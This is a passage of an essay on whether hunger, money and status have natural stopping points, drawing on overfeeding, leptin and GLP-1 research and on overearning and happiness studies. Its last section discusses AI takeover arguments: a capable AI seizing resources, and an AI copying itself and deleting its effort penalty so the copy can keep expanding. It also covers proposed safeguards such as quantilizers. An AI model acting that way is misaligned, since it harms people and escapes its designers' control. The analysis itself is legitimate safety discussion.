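Animals show a much clearer response to overfeeding. In *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*, researchers pumped liquid food into the stomachs of mice, giving them 50% more energy than they needed. The mice gained about 28% of their weight in two weeks. From the fifth day they ate nothing on their own, and they returned to their original weight within a week after the pumping stopped. Obese mice had this protection too. Lund and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two overfed rhesus monkeys refused all food for up to 35 days.

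So a strong urge to stop exists in at least some mammals. But these animals had gained a lot of weight very fast. A 70-kilogram person would have to gain nearly 20 kilograms in two weeks to match the mice. The experiments show that the body eventually resists a large surplus strongly, but they don't show how it responds to a small one.

#### Sharing an overfed animal's blood

The blood seems to carry a signal that restrains eating. In 1959 the physiologist Romaine Hervey surgically joined pairs of rats so that a little blood passed between them, a technique called parabiosis. He then damaged a part of the brain that restrains eating in one rat in each pair. That rat overate and became obese, while its partner lost interest in food and grew very thin. The obese rat probably produced the signal but couldn't detect it with its damaged brain, while its partner could.

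In 1984 Ruth Harris and Roy Martin made one rat in each pair obese by tube-feeding it rather than by damaging its brain. The partners again lost a lot of fat, but this time without eating significantly less. Lund and colleagues think these and later experiments suggest that as many as three signals may reduce body fat.

Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, could be one of them, but it can't easily explain the whole effect. After overfeeding ends, rodents' leptin returns to normal within a couple of days, but the animals keep eating too little for several more. Leptin seems to be necessary for a lasting response, since rats without working leptin receptors start overeating again within about a day. In another experiment, researchers kept fat tissue from overfed rats in a fluid, and that fluid cut the food intake of leptin-deficient mice by 78%. To match that effect with leptin alone,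 they needed 20 times as much leptin as the fluid contained.

Nobody has identified the missing signal. Ranea-Robles, Lund and Clemmensen (2022), in *The physiology of experimental overfeeding in animals*, point out that biologists know several mechanisms that resist weight loss but very few that resist gain. The monkeys that starved themselves for weeks show that resistance to gain can still be strong.

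### Is leptin resistance a disease?

Leptin is the best evidence that at least one of the body's signals counters weight loss more strongly than weight gain. When leptin falls, as it does during a fast, people and mice get hungrier and burn less energy. People and mice born without leptin eat enormously and become very obese, and leptin injections reverse this. But extra leptin has only a modest effect on people who already make their own. In a 1999 trial led by Steven Heymsfield, obese people on the highest dose lost about 7 kilograms in 24 weeks, but only eight people took that dose for the full 24 weeks, and their results varied widely.

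Many researchers call this weak response "leptin resistance", by analogy with the insulin resistance that leads to type 2 diabetes. They think a healthy person would eat less as leptin rises, and that obesity develops because this response has failed. Speakman and Elmquist argue that the weak response is not a failure, because leptin controls only the lower limit on body fat. In their model, a fall in leptin below a certain level signals a risk of starvation, but a rise above that level signals nothing in particular, just as a car's fuel light comes on when the tank is nearly empty but doesn't show when it is full.

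The two accounts predict different effects of extra leptin on lean, healthy animals. If the response to high leptin is normally strong and obesity destroys it, these animals should lose weight. If leptin only keeps weight above a lower limit, extra leptin should do little for lean animals that are already well fed. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* describes a direct comparison in which leptin reduced the weight of lean mice but not of obese ones. Speakman and Elmquist themselves cite evidence that partly lowering leptin in obesity makes the body respond to it better. Both results suggest that animals lose some sensitivity to leptin as they get fatter.

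This doesn't make leptin resistance a disease in the usual sense. Many biological signals have less effect as their levels rise, and leptin often still affects reproduction normally in obese people. Most likely, leptin evolved mainly to warn of shortage, has a limited effect once there is no shortage, and loses more of that effect during prolonged obesity. The weak response to added leptin therefore can't show that the limits on eating have failed, since another signal may normally enforce the upper limit.

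### A weighing scale in the legs

One candidate for that other signal is the pressure that body weight puts on the leg bones. A research group in Gothenburg calls this mechanism the gravitostat. The researchers implanted heavy capsules in some mice and light ones in others. The mice with heavy capsules lost enough of their own weight that after two weeks their total weight was close to normal, and they regained the lost weight when the researchers removed the capsules. Mice without osteocytes, a type of bone cell that may sense pressure, responded less.

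The capsules worked better in obese mice than in lean ones, the opposite of the pattern for leptin. This would fit a mechanism that defends an upper limit on weight. Birds may have a similar mechanism, because homing pigeons that carried equipment weighing 5% of their body weight lost about that much weight.

An animal with a heavy object in its belly may instead eat less because it is stressed, as the Gothenburg group acknowledges. In a small trial from the same group, *Increased weight loading reduces body weight and body fat in obese subjects* (2020), obese adults wore weighted vests for eight hours a day for three weeks. Those in heavy vests lost about 1.4% more of their weight than those in light ones. This is encouraging, but wearing a heavy vest also takes energy. The hypothesis also has to explain why obese people, who carry a heavy load every day, don't lose weight because of it.

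### People who stay thin

Some people are very thin without dieting or illness. Researchers call this constitutional thinness if the person's body mass index is 17.5 or less, which is about 54 kilograms or less for someone 1.75 metres tall. Many of these people want to gain weight and say they can't.

Lund and colleagues suggest that some people have an unusually low and strict upper limit on weight, so that even a small gain provokes a strong response. People prone to obesity would have a much higher limit. Young Massa men in northern Cameroon show similar differences during a traditional fattening session. Some get fat easily, while others have to work hard at it.

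The drifty gene hypothesis explains why some people stay thin more easily than the thrifty gene hypothesis does. But a single set point that varies from person to person could also explain it, as could differences in appetite or energy use unrelated to any weight limit.

### Drugs that strengthen satiety

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and it helps end eating. According to *Circulating glucagon-like peptide-1 increases in response to short-term overfeeding in men*, GLP-1 levels rose in young men who ate 70% more than usual for a week. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, but semaglutide, a drug that activates the same receptors, lasts about a week and so keeps activating them between meals.

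In a 2021 study led by Martin Friedrichsen, obese adults who had taken semaglutide for 20 weeks ate 35% less at an all-you-can-eat lunch than those on a placebo. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings. Their stomachs were not emptying measurably more slowly by then, so the drug's effects on the brain probably account for most of the difference.

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), Wilding, Batterham and colleagues tested semaglutide against a placebo in 1,961 adults. After 68 weeks, those on the drug had lost 14.9% of their weight, compared with 2.4% for those on the placebo. Tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone called GIP, has a larger effect. In *Tirzepatide Once Weekly for the Treatment of Obesity* (2022), Jastreboff, Aronne and colleagues report a loss of 20.9% after 72 weeks on the highest dose, compared with 3.1% on a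 placebo.

#### What happens when people stop

In two trials, researchers gave every participant a weight-loss drug, then switched some to a placebo without telling them. The drug was semaglutide in Rubino, Abrahamsson and colleagues (2021) and tirzepatide in Aronne, Sattar and colleagues (2024).

| Drug | Weight lost before the switch | Change afterwards on placebo | Change afterwards on the drug |
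|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 10.6% in 20 weeks | +6.9% in 48 weeks | −7.9% in 48 weeks |
| Tirzepatide | 20.9% in 36 weeks | +14.0% in 52 weeks | −5.5% in 52 weeks |

The regain shows that the drugs hold weight down only while people take them. They don't permanently reset whatever the body defends.

The rapid regain after people stop weight-loss drugs is also hard to explain if the body is indifferent to its weight between two widely separated limits. Suppose someone has limits at 70 and 100 kilograms, weighs 100, and loses 15 with the help of a drug. At 85 kilograms they should feel no pressure to regain. Tempting food could still push their weight back up, but people usually take many years to gain that much, whereas people who stop these drugs regain most of the lost weight within one or two years. Defenders of two limits can reply that the limits are closer together, or that the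 lower one rises after years of obesity. Either reply makes their model harder to distinguish from one with a single set point.

#### Alcohol and other cravings

Some patients on these drugs say they have lost interest in alcohol and cigarettes as well as food. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*. They gave 48 people who were not seeking treatment either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on the drug drank less when offered alcohol in a laboratory, reported less craving, and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they didn't drink on significantly fewer days. Among the few who smoked, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on the placebo.

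Exenatide, an older drug of the same type, did less well. In a 2022 trial led by Mette Klausen, 127 people with alcohol use disorder took exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks, and the drug did not significantly reduce heavy drinking overall. It seemed to help patients who were also obese, but it made things worse for some of the leaner ones. The same Danish group designed another trial, SEMALCO, to test semaglutide for 26 weeks in 108 people with both alcohol use disorder and obesity. Even a clear benefit in that trial would not show whether semaglutide helps people who are not obese.

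If the effect on alcohol holds up, these drugs do more than make people feel full, because a full stomach is not an obvious reason to want fewer cigarettes. They may make rewards in general less tempting, as we would expect under the fourth view if they act on wanting. But trials would need to measure liking separately to show this, because people might also drink less if the drug makes alcohol less pleasant or causes nausea, a common side effect.

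None of this explains why natural satiety is as strong as it is. A drug that strengthens a signal shows only that a stronger signal would have an effect. Aspirin lowers a fever, but that doesn't mean fever is a defect or that evolution made it too strong. The drugs also activate the receptors for far longer than any meal does, so they can't show how well the natural hormone limited eating in the past.

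### Which views fit best

The body also resists gaining weight, sometimes very strongly. The main difference seems to be when the resistance starts. Losing a few kilograms makes people hungrier, while gaining a few has no clear effect on how much they eat. This is roughly what the first view predicts if a moderate excess did little harm to human ancestors and selection against it was weak. The body's resistance to weight gain counts against the cruder claim that humans never needed to limit it.

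The differences between people favour the second view's account of decay, at least for explaining why some people become obese and others don't. The obese mice that still resisted overfeeding suggest that the brake can keep working at a higher weight. The evidence for mismatch is weaker. The twins recovered more completely than the people who ate fast food, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. The drug trials give the fourth view a little support, and none of these findings address the third.

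It is less clear whether the body defends a single set point, which may be high in obese people, or two limits with a zone of indifference between them. Researchers could find out by changing people's weight and then letting them eat freely. They would first need to find a diet on which each person's weight stays level, so that tempting food doesn't push everyone upwards. They would then move people to several different weights, hold them there long enough for the immediate effects of over- or undereating to pass, and see where each person ended up. Take someone who has either a single set point at 75 kilograms or two limits at 70 and 80:

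| Weight when free eating begins | Final weight with one set point | Final weight with two limits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 kg | 75 kg | 70 kg |
| 72 kg | 75 kg | 72 kg |
| 78 kg | 75 kg | 78 kg |
| 85 kg | 75 kg | 80 kg |

A person with a set point always returns to the same weight, while the final weight of a person with two limits depends on where they started. The experiment would have to last many months, because a body that burns more energy as it gets heavier will drift towards a middle weight even if appetite does not change with weight. Measuring how much people eat, as well as their weight, would help to separate that drift from a real change in the desire for food.

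## Do desires for money, possessions and status have a limit?

An overfed monkey eventually refuses food, but the human body has no signal for having enough money, goods or status. If people do stop wanting more of these, something else must stop them, such as the effort of earning, their idea of a good life, or the people around them.

### Why rank has no fixed amount

Natural selection favors relative reproductive success. A couple that raises three children will have a growing share of their village's descendants if most other couples raise two, but a shrinking share if most raise four.

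A desire lacks a natural stopping point when the benefit of having something depends on how much rivals have. Suppose a bride's family accepts the suitor who offers the most cattle. A man offering twenty beats a rival offering fifteen but loses to one offering twenty-five, so no number is reliably enough. If he and his rival both double their herds, the same man wins, but both have worked harder. Selection on hunger is just as relative, yet hunger has a limit, because the amount of food a body can use hardly depends on what the neighbours eat.

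Economists call a good positional when its value to a person depends on how much of it others have. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds with the same prices. About half preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Far fewer preferred a shorter holiday that was longer than other people's to a longer one that was shorter than other people's. Some of the desire for income therefore seems to be a desire for rank, though about half chose the larger income.

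People don't always want the top rank. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in *The Origins of Deference* (2012) that people who thought they had little to contribute to a group often preferred a lower rank in it. High rank brings duties and rivals, so a person may stop trying to rise before reaching the top.

Wanting more also does not reliably lead to more descendants. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,367 Dutch adults. Greedier people had higher household incomes and more sexual partners, but shorter relationships and fewer children. Before contraception, more partners may have meant more children, at least for men, so this result is weak evidence of how selection acted in the past.

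### Money as insurance

Body fat protects against a shortage of food. Money can buy food, medicine, shelter or a way out of a war, and its owners don't have to know in advance which they will need. In the drive-reduction model, the total reward for meeting one need is fixed, so something that can meet a hundred needs has a far larger total reward, though still a finite one.

Each addition to a reserve also provides less insurance than the last. Suppose a household has one chance in ten of an emergency each year, and its savings have to last ten years. Savings that cover one emergency have a 26% chance of falling short. That chance drops to 7% if they cover two emergencies and 0.2% if they cover four. The risk of starvation falls in much the same way as body fat increases.

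Extra fat makes an animal easier to catch, while extra savings do their owner little harm. The sensible limit on money therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to earn, and a person who earns easily should save much more than one who earns with difficulty. Possessions fall between fat and money, because a forager has to carry them to the next camp and a householder has limited room to store them.

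### What people say would be enough

Many economics textbooks state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this by asking 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. Participants chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with prizes rising tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every lottery had the same chance of winning, so that people would not choose a small prize just because it seemed easier to get (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*).

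Only a minority in each country chose the top prize of $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that 39% of Indonesians, 32% of Americans, 11% of Russians and 8% of Chinese did. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The most common choices were between $1 million and $10 million. Very few people chose $1 billion, but more chose the maximum. This suggests that some people had a particular life in mind, while others simply wanted as much as possible.

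The share choosing the maximum was not related to a country's economic development. It was higher in countries where people put more emphasis on the group and accept greater inequality of power, and among younger people and city-dwellers. People who chose the maximum were more likely to say they would spend the money on social problems, although most still planned to spend it on themselves. They ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did.

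#### Would they stop when they got there?

The participants had nothing at stake in these answers. Someone may name $10 million because asking for more sounds greedy, then want $20 million after getting used to the first $10 million. A person could also choose $100 billion without having unlimited wants, since choosing a larger prize required no sacrifice and the winner could give away the rest.

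Even a sincere limit may not affect what someone does if it is high enough. Someone who saves $20,000 a year would need 500 years to save $10 million, ignoring interest. Nearly everyone would make the same decision about whether to work next week with a limit of $10 million as with no limit.

In an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991, people reported which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

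*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain argues in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that Easterlin reached a different result because he selected particular age groups and years, and sometimes used education in place of income. Only about half of those surveyed said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

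The reanalysis makes it hard to claim that everyone's wants keep pace with their income, but it doesn't show that rich people have stopped wanting more. A person who already has all ten goods may want a yacht, which wasn't on the list. Comparing richer people with poorer ones also can't show how one person's wants change after a pay rise. Bain says journal reviewers objected to the short list in his work but had not done so in Easterlin's. He may be right about the double standard, but the objection applies to both studies.

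Bain also quotes an economist and journal editor who said that very few economists believe wants are literally unlimited. Economic models usually assume only that people prefer more to less over the range they are likely to face. The survey of 33 countries is compatible with that assumption, because few people are likely to face a choice between $10 million and $100 million.

### Working for more than one can use

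To see whether people stop earning when they have enough, researchers need to know how much is enough. That is nearly impossible to know in ordinary life, because someone who works late may enjoy the job, fear illness or want to leave money to a child. *Overearning* (2013), by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, reports experiments that removed these reasons.

Participants listened to pleasant piano music at a computer. They could earn chocolates by pressing a key that interrupted the music with a noise like sawing wood. "High earners" needed 20 noises for each chocolate and "low earners" needed 120. Afterwards they could eat the chocolates they had earned but had to leave behind any they didn't eat. They knew these rules beforehand, and according to Hune-Brown's *Why People Work For Rewards They’ll Never Get to Enjoy*, their only task was to make themselves as happy as possible.

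The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). A separate group who were told about the experiment said that about four chocolates would be best. The averages give a rough estimate of how much noise each group heard, and how much the high earners needed to hear to earn the 4.3 chocolates they ate.

| Noises per chocolate | Chocolates earned | Noises heard | Noises needed for 4.3 chocolates |
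|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 | 214 | 86 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 300 | 516 |

The high earners listened to more than twice as much noise as they needed. The low earners listened to somewhat more than the high earners, but far less than six times as much. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people worked until they were tired, whatever they were earning, and call this mindless accumulation. People who stop when tired earn too much when earning is easy and too little when it is hard, so the finding doesn't show a general hunger for more.

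The next experiment, in which participants earned jokes, makes it less likely that caution explains the extra chocolates. A cautious participant might have earned a few spare chocolates in case they turned out to be hungrier than expected, since this meant only hearing some more noise, and a participant who ran out couldn't go back for more. But extra jokes did harm, because a computer showed participants all of their jokes within three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, which allowed 27 seconds for each joke. People earned 11.3, which left 16 seconds. When the researchers first asked how many jokes they wanted, people earned only 6.9 and were happier at the end.

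#### What a cap on earnings did

In a third experiment, everyone earned a chocolate for every 10 noises. After 12 chocolates, some participants learned that they could earn no more, and others that they could continue. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that those with the cap worked less and rated themselves happier. They could keep playing the noise for no reward, but Hune-Brown says that nobody did, so the work itself was not the attraction. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* reports that people earned an average of about 15 chocolates without the cap and 9 with it, and that both groups ate about 7. If so, the cap saved people effort without reducing how much they ate.

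In *When enough is not enough*, another research group (Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues, 2020) also found overearning in two laboratory studies, one of 153 people and one that tested 185 people once and 133 of them a second time. People overearned less the second time, but they still overearned. Greedier people overearned more, and a follow-up survey suggested that this was because they cared more about pursuing wealth, not because they minded the work less. This link with greed would be surprising if everyone overearned purely out of inattention.

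All these experiments used small rewards and work that lasted minutes. Hsee does not claim that the results apply directly to real careers. People choosing how many years to work have far more time to notice that they have more than they can use, but they also have more reasons to keep working.

#### Hours of work

Working hours are a rough guide to how much people will give up for more money. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour week within a century. Output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but Chicago Booth Review reports that the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. By 2012, Americans content with 1950 levels of output could have worked fewer than 500 hours a year.

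They didn't necessarily want more without limit. Employers usually offer a full-time job or none, and many of the things people now pay for, such as better medicine, didn't exist in 1950. Hune-Brown also cites figures showing that by 2006 the best-paid American workers were twice as likely as the worst-paid to work long hours, the reverse of the older pattern. But better-paid people give up more money for each hour off, so a person could work longer after a pay rise without wanting money any more than before. A windfall avoids this problem because it leaves hourly pay unchanged, and Swedish lottery winners cut their earnings only modestly.

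### Do foragers want less?

Mobile foragers own little, and most share food widely. In *The Original Affluent Society*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that they have few possessions because they want few, and that this makes them easy to satisfy. If he is right, unlimited wants are a product of markets or farming. Another possibility is that foragers would like more but their neighbours don't let them keep it.

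Richard Lee's *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969) describes how neighbours do this. Lee bought an enormous ox as a gift for the !Kung foragers he was studying, and for days they told him it was a bag of bones. They later explained that they belittle every large kill because a successful young hunter may start to think of himself as a chief. Such a custom would serve little purpose if nobody were tempted to rise above the others.

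The Hadza of Tanzania have similar habits. James Woodburn reports in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) that a man who kills a large animal has to share the meat with the whole camp, and that men constantly gamble for one another's arrows and other goods, which keeps anyone from building up a store. Nicolas Peterson argues in *Demand Sharing* (1993) that much of what looks like generosity among foragers is a response to requests that are hard to refuse, and that people sometimes hide what they have to avoid being asked. When Frank Marlowe let Hadza people divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner, they kept most of it. This shows that they wanted to keep some money, but the sums were too small to show whether that desire has a limit.

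Sharing also reduces the benefit of owning more. Suppose a hunter working alone comes home with nothing on four days out of five. If ten such hunters share what they catch, and their luck is independent, they all fail on only about one day in nine. Foragers who share therefore have less reason to store food, especially if it will rot or has to be carried. Accumulating little may then be a sensible response to their circumstances, and would not require small desires or constant policing.

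Foragers who could store wealth help separate these explanations. The peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America lived mainly by fishing. They dried large quantities of salmon, settled in permanent villages, and had hereditary nobles and slaves. Their chiefs competed for prestige at feasts called potlatches, where they gave away or destroyed great quantities of goods. So living by foraging doesn't in itself keep wants small. The potlatch also shows that people can still want status after they stop wanting to keep possessions, since the chiefs gained rank by parting with theirs.

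This comparison counts against Sahlins's argument as a general claim about foragers. But it doesn't show whether Hadza hunters privately want to accumulate goods, because settled people also have more uses for them. The best evidence would come from following the same families as they settled or took paid work. If their wants were limited, their possessions should level off even after their neighbours could no longer demand a share.

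### Does more money stop making people happier?

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being in the United States rose with income and then flattened somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Many people took this to be how much income is enough. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no such plateau. In his study, 33,391 employed American adults gave more than 1.7 million reports of how they felt when prompted on their phones at various moments. Happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. This means that going from $50,000 to $100,000 is associated with the same increase in happiness as going from $100,000 to $200,000, so each extra dollar is associated with a smaller increase than the one before.

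The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that the flattening did occur, but only among the least happy 20% of people. Knowledge at Wharton reports that happiness in this group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped rising. Among people of middling happiness it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people gave cheerful answers, so it could detect when people became less miserable much better than when fairly happy people became happier.

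In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 people from his American sample with two groups of much wealthier people from earlier research, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. People on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthy groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

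Xataka On's *To No One’s Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does* reports that Killingsworth published this study himself, without peer review. The wealthy groups rated their lives, not their feelings from moment to moment. All of these studies also compare different people, and cheerful or healthy people may earn more. Still, the evidence is against a plateau at any ordinary income, at least for most people.

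#### Why a plateau would not mean that people had enough

Even if happiness did stop rising at an income of $100,000, people earning that much might still want more. A lawyer might want a partnership because a rival had one, or want money for her children. People can also keep wanting something without liking it. And those who expected more money to make them happier would keep pursuing it even if they were wrong.

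Conversely, people may stop seeking more money even when it would make them happier. A nurse whose happiness would rise a little with every extra dollar might refuse overtime because she would rather see her friends. To learn whether someone wants more money, researchers have to find out what that person would give up to get it.

Surveys of greedy people, who by definition want more than others do, illustrate the difference. In the Dutch sample they were less satisfied with their lives, but *How Do Profiles of Greed Map onto Multifaceted Well-Being?* reports no significant difference in life satisfaction between people low and high in greed. A strong desire for more seems compatible with either result.

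### Is this the same asymmetry as in eating?

The desire to earn most resembles hunger in how poorly it matches need. Hsee's participants earned more than they needed, much as people overeat soft, energy-rich food, and he and his colleagues suggest a similar cause. When earning was hard, people who worked until they were tired rarely ended up with too much, so they had little use for a separate signal to stop. On this account, people now earn too much because they have kept the old habit while earning has become easier. But asking a single question almost eliminated the excess in the joke experiment, and nobody expects a question to do that for hunger. The excess earning therefore seems to come more from inattention than from a powerful urge.

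The desire for money has a weaker upper limit than appetite does. People do resist losing money more than they pursue gaining it, and in many experiments they refuse a 50-50 bet unless the possible win is about twice the possible loss. But a body that has gained a lot of weight eventually suppresses appetite, whereas a rich person doesn't usually find more money unpleasant. People mostly stop earning because they are tired, have other uses for their time, or have neighbours who claim a share. These limits can be effective, and the people in the 33-country survey who named modest sums may have had them in mind.

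Status differs from food and money because the amount that is enough changes whenever a rival gains. A person who keeps competing for rank may therefore be judging the situation accurately rather than failing to stop. Researchers could distinguish competition for rank from mindless accumulation by repeating the chocolate experiment with a public list of who had earned the most. If people were working for rank, asking them how many chocolates they wanted should reduce their earnings much less, because the number they needed would depend on how many others earned.

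## Building a stopping point into an artificial agent

An artificial agent may have none of the limits, such as tiredness, that stop people from earning more, so its designers would have to build one in. Some critics doubt that this would work.

### One unsatisfied want

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the book's online resources, they ask whether such an AI might take what it wants and then leave people alone. They start with a diver whose air supply fails. The diver fights to reach the surface, then breathes normally and doesn't stockpile oxygen. Desires for wealth or a better world are harder to satisfy, so a person who has these as well as easily satisfied desires will always want something more.

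An AI with many wants might satisfy nearly all of them with the output of one power station and still have a use for every other resource it could reach. Yudkowsky and Soares describe three ways this could happen. One of its wants may have no limit. The AI may never be fully certain that it has achieved a goal, so it may keep using resources to reduce its doubt. Or it may want to protect something forever, and build defences against threats that might arrive in millions of years. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could go on checking the paint and guarding the car. They argue that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard to satisfy.

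Suppose an agent has 99 wants, each worth 1 point and fully met by one unit of resources. A hundredth want adds 0.001 points for every unit beyond those 99. This last want is trivial compared with the others, but once they are met, it is the only thing that affects what the agent does next.

#### What the argument assumes

By this argument, the agent would prefer to have more. It will take more only if doing so requires little effort and few resources, nothing else it cares about weighs against taking more, and it acts on the sum of all its preferences.

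Even a little effort can stop the agent. If the effort of gathering a unit subtracts 0.002 points, the agent won't act on a desire that adds only 0.001 points per unit. Effort can also limit how often the agent checks its work. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 point, the agent starts out 50% sure that it has finished, and each check halves its doubt. The eighth check is worth about 0.002 points and the ninth slightly less than 0.001, so if the effort of each check subtracts 0.001 points, the agent stops after eight. If it subtracted a thousandth of that, the agent would make only ten more checks. Doubt therefore need not lead the agent to use many resources, provided that each check halves the doubt and takes the same effort. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI with vast resources and no better use for them, and for that AI the effort may subtract close to zero points.

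Yudkowsky and Soares compare the danger to people with what has happened to chimpanzees. Humans have destroyed chimpanzee habitat mostly because they wanted land and wood, and they didn't have to give up any of their own land to get them. However, adding preferences together can also restrain an agent. If it loses 1,000 points for destroying a forest, it won't clear the trees to gain a few more units worth 0.001 points each. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would need some reason to leave people resources it could use itself, and they think that even an AI that wanted to keep people around would probably be bad for them. So the argument depends at least as much on whether developers can give an AI the right values as on whether its wants have limits.

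People don't always act on the sum of their preferences. In the 33-country survey, most people passed up the largest prize even though they had nothing to lose by choosing it. But the prizes were imaginary, and training could make an AI much more consistent than a person, because an agent that misses chances to improve its score will usually score lower. Nobody knows how consistent training can make an AI.

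An AI whose wants have a limit could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might need a whole solar system before it had enough. It might also attack people because they could build a rival AI, or make the Earth uninhabitable because its work starts here. A limit would protect people only if it were low and the agent had little reason to fear interference.

### Good enough is not the same as moderate

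In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon described people as satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A designer could give an agent a similar rule, such as accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing 100 paperclips. Buying a box of paperclips would pass, but so would seizing a factory, because the rule sets a minimum result but doesn't limit how the agent reaches it. The choice depends on which plan the agent considers first. An agent could also satisfy the rule by building a second agent that makes as many paperclips as it can.

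A person who wants paperclips will usually think of buying some before building a factory to make them. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to give an agent a similar bias towards ordinary plans. Her agent, called a quantilizer, starts with actions that people might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by how well they would serve the goal, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

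The agent scales up the total probability of the remaining actions from q to 1. Each action therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was, and the expected harm grows by at most the same factor. Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster that scores better than any other plan.

| Plans the agent keeps | Highest chance of choosing the disaster |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000,000 |
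| Best 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only the single best | Certain |

The limit applies to one choice at a time. An agent that keeps the best 1% and makes 10,000 separate choices could have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Quantilizing also helps little with tasks that people almost never manage, because the starting range contains few good plans for them. It limits how unusual the agent's actions are but doesn't give the agent a stopping point. Satisficing limits how good the result has to be, so a designer might want both.

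### Several needs in balance

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, thinks designers should give an agent several goals at once, most of them with a target the agent can overshoot. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) base this on biology, where an excess can harm what the organism was trying to protect. For goals with no natural target, such as money, they recommend diminishing returns.

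One way to write such goals is the squared deficit from the drive-reduction model, with one term for each need:

penalty = (target₁ − actual₁)² + (target₂ − actual₂)² + …

Suppose two needs are each 10 units short, and the agent has 10 units to give. If the penalty is the sum of the squared shortfalls, using all 10 units on one need leaves a penalty of 100, while splitting them evenly leaves 50. If the penalty were the sum of the shortfalls themselves, both choices would leave 10, and the agent would have no reason to balance its needs. A surplus also brings a penalty, so the agent, unlike a satisficer, has a reason to avoid excess.

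This removes the unlimited want on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, but the agent still has reason to reduce its doubt and defend its level. The average squared deviation equals the square of the average deviation plus the variance, so an agent whose level is right on average but varies with a standard deviation of 3 still expects a penalty of 9. It could reduce that penalty with better sensors or thicker walls. A penalty-free range of levels, similar to the zone between the two limits that Speakman and Elmquist propose for body fat, would help, but the level could still leave the range by bad luck.

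Squared penalties also grow without limit as the shortfall increases. A shortfall of 100 units brings a penalty of 10,000 points, so an agent deprived of something might take extreme measures to get it. Someone who could create such a shortage might also use it to control the agent.

#### Delegating the excess

In a 2025 online discussion of Pihlakas's proposal, a critic imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all thought and effort slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin itself, but with little effort it could copy its own program, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build the fortress. Adding other goals doesn't obviously prevent this, because the AI can attend to them while the copy works.

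Pihlakas replied that an agent that delegates to its copies should answer for whatever they do. The copies should also have balanced goals, so they would stop building walls once other needs became more pressing. And a customer who orders 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away, so the number in the bin doesn't have to stay at 100.

These rules are sensible, but the critic's point was that an agent might have no desire to follow them. To meet the objection, the agent's own penalty would have to include the effort it causes in others. If launching a copy takes 1 unit of effort and the copy then uses 10,000, the agent should count 10,001. A designer can measure this effort when the copy runs on the same computer. Measuring it is much harder when the agent hires a contractor or persuades someone to help, because the designer has to decide how much of that person's work the agent caused.

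### Can a language model hold two targets?

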